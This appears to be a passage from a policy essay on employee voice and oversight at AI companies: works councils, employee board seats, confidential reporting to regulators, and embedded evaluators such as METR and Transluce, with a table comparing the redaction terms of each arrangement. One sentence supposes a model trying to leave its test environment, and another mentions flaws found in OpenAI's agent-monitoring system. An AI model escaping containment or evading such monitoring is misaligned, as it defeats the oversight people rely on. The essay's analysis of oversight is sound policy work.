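The investor writing for Brookings in early 2025 suggested giving AI staff formal power through a council to advise executives and an elected representative on the board. They thought employees would use this power well because they have less ego at stake than executives and come from a wider range of backgrounds. That may be true, but employees can be more varied than executives and still be very different from the public.

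Works councils, which are advisory councils elected by staff, are common in Germany, where any workplace with at least five employees can have one. The employer needs the council's agreement on some matters, such as working hours and technology that monitors staff, and must inform or consult it about others. At an AI company, a council would give ordinary engineers regular access to executives, which only famous researchers can now count on. German law also makes it hard to dismiss council members, so they can object with less fear.

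A German council can't veto a product, however, and its members must keep trade secrets, so it could do little for an employee who wanted to stop a release or warn the public. It might also spend most of its time on pay and job security, since many employees elect it to protect those. In the United States, a 1935 law bars employers from setting up or controlling organisations that deal with them over pay and working conditions. OpenAI therefore couldn't copy the German model in full, though a council that discussed only the safety of AI models might be lawful.

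### Employee seats on boards

A director has more power than a council member because the board can dismiss the chief executive. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff elect half of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. Shareholders can usually still outvote the staff's representatives because the chair, whom shareholders normally choose, has a second vote in a tie.

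The Brookings investor expected some staff to worry that giving employees more power would slow their company down, but argued that it need not. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies that had to give employees a third of board seats with similar companies founded just after a 1994 reform had removed the requirement. The companies with employee directors invested more, if anything, and paid about the same wages. This supports the investor's argument, but it also gives little reason to expect that employee directors would make AI companies slow down.

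Employee directors may also fail to notice or stop wrongdoing. They held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company was cheating on emissions tests. A director elected by OpenAI's staff in 2023 would almost certainly have voted to keep Altman. Employees who own a lot of shares may elect a director who thinks much like a shareholder.

### Regular channels to regulators

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report something exceptional, but a regulator could also collect routine reports from staff. American aviation has had such a system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally doesn't fine people for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days.

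An AI version could accept a report that a model had tried to leave its test environment, even if the attempt failed and nobody broke a law. Officials might then notice the same fault at three companies that had each thought their case was a fluke. This would also answer much of the democratic objection, because employees would supply facts and public officials would decide what to do about them.

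The system would fail if those officials lacked the expertise to understand the reports or the power to act on them. Officials could also misuse the reports. An administration that has already punished Anthropic for refusing its terms might use an honest report of a fault as an excuse to punish it again. Sending reports to a body that can't punish anyone, as American aviation does, would reduce this danger. Even if reports are anonymous, a useful one from a team of six may contain enough detail for a manager to guess who wrote it.

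### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators let outsiders check what executives and employees say about a model. The evaluators can examine evidence and publish their conclusions, while the company keeps control of its decisions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of the company's August risk report, needs approval before it can publish.

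OpenAI had tried a much narrower arrangement in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). In November the non-profit Transluce set out the terms of another OpenAI pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The companies' powers to withhold information differed across these two pilots and METR's separate study of Anthropic's research.

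| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | What the company could withhold | Could evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July–August | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort on site | Everything beyond a broad public summary, plus sensitive details in the summary | Not independently |
| Anthropic with METR, study of AI research, August–October | Internal data, staff interviews and the private risk report | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
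| Anthropic with METR, embedded team announced in October | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture; narrow categories of information in reports | Yes, and they could publicly dispute them |
| OpenAI with Transluce, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Results on internal-only models; other non-public information | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

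The summer pilot gave the public the least information. OpenAI received a 61-page report on weaknesses in its monitoring system, and everyone else got the summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

In the study of Anthropic's research, METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what was speeding up the company's work could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

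McCandlish's argument is reasonable, since publishing the methods could make the race worse. But it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement, the kind of opacity Cotra had warned about six weeks earlier. METR's word is still more credible than Anthropic's alone, because METR accepts no payment for such work and published an awkward finding in the same month that Anthropic sold shares to the public.

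The restriction on Transluce may matter more. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish anything about that model. Some employees told Axios in November that unreleased models were the ones they feared. The board's Safety and Security Committee will still receive Transluce's full findings, and Transluce says it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

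### How embedded evaluation could fail

NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that both had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. An evaluator who is too critical may not be invited back. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that this had affected how it designed an earlier pilot. For example, it offered companies a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without any announcement. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies also give it free access to their models.

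Anthropic compared the October arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, thought the comparison counted against Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of examiners, but six people can't audit a frontier AI company (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

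Bank examiners also have more power than METR. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them home, and their regulator can issue orders and fines, while METR can only publish. Even with that power, examiners can become too close to the people they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review by David Beim, a finance professor, who found that its supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks.

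Evaluators also need employees to be candid, because staff know which results look odd and which documents to ask for. Anthropic lets its staff talk to METR much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. OpenAI's staff may be less forthcoming after the October dismissals, and the company restricts what Apollo Research can publish from conversations with staff.

Congress could remove some of these weaknesses by having a public agency choose the evaluators, settle disputes over redactions, and protect employees who speak to the evaluators. A company could then no longer drop an evaluator for being critical, though it might lobby the agency to appoint a more lenient one.
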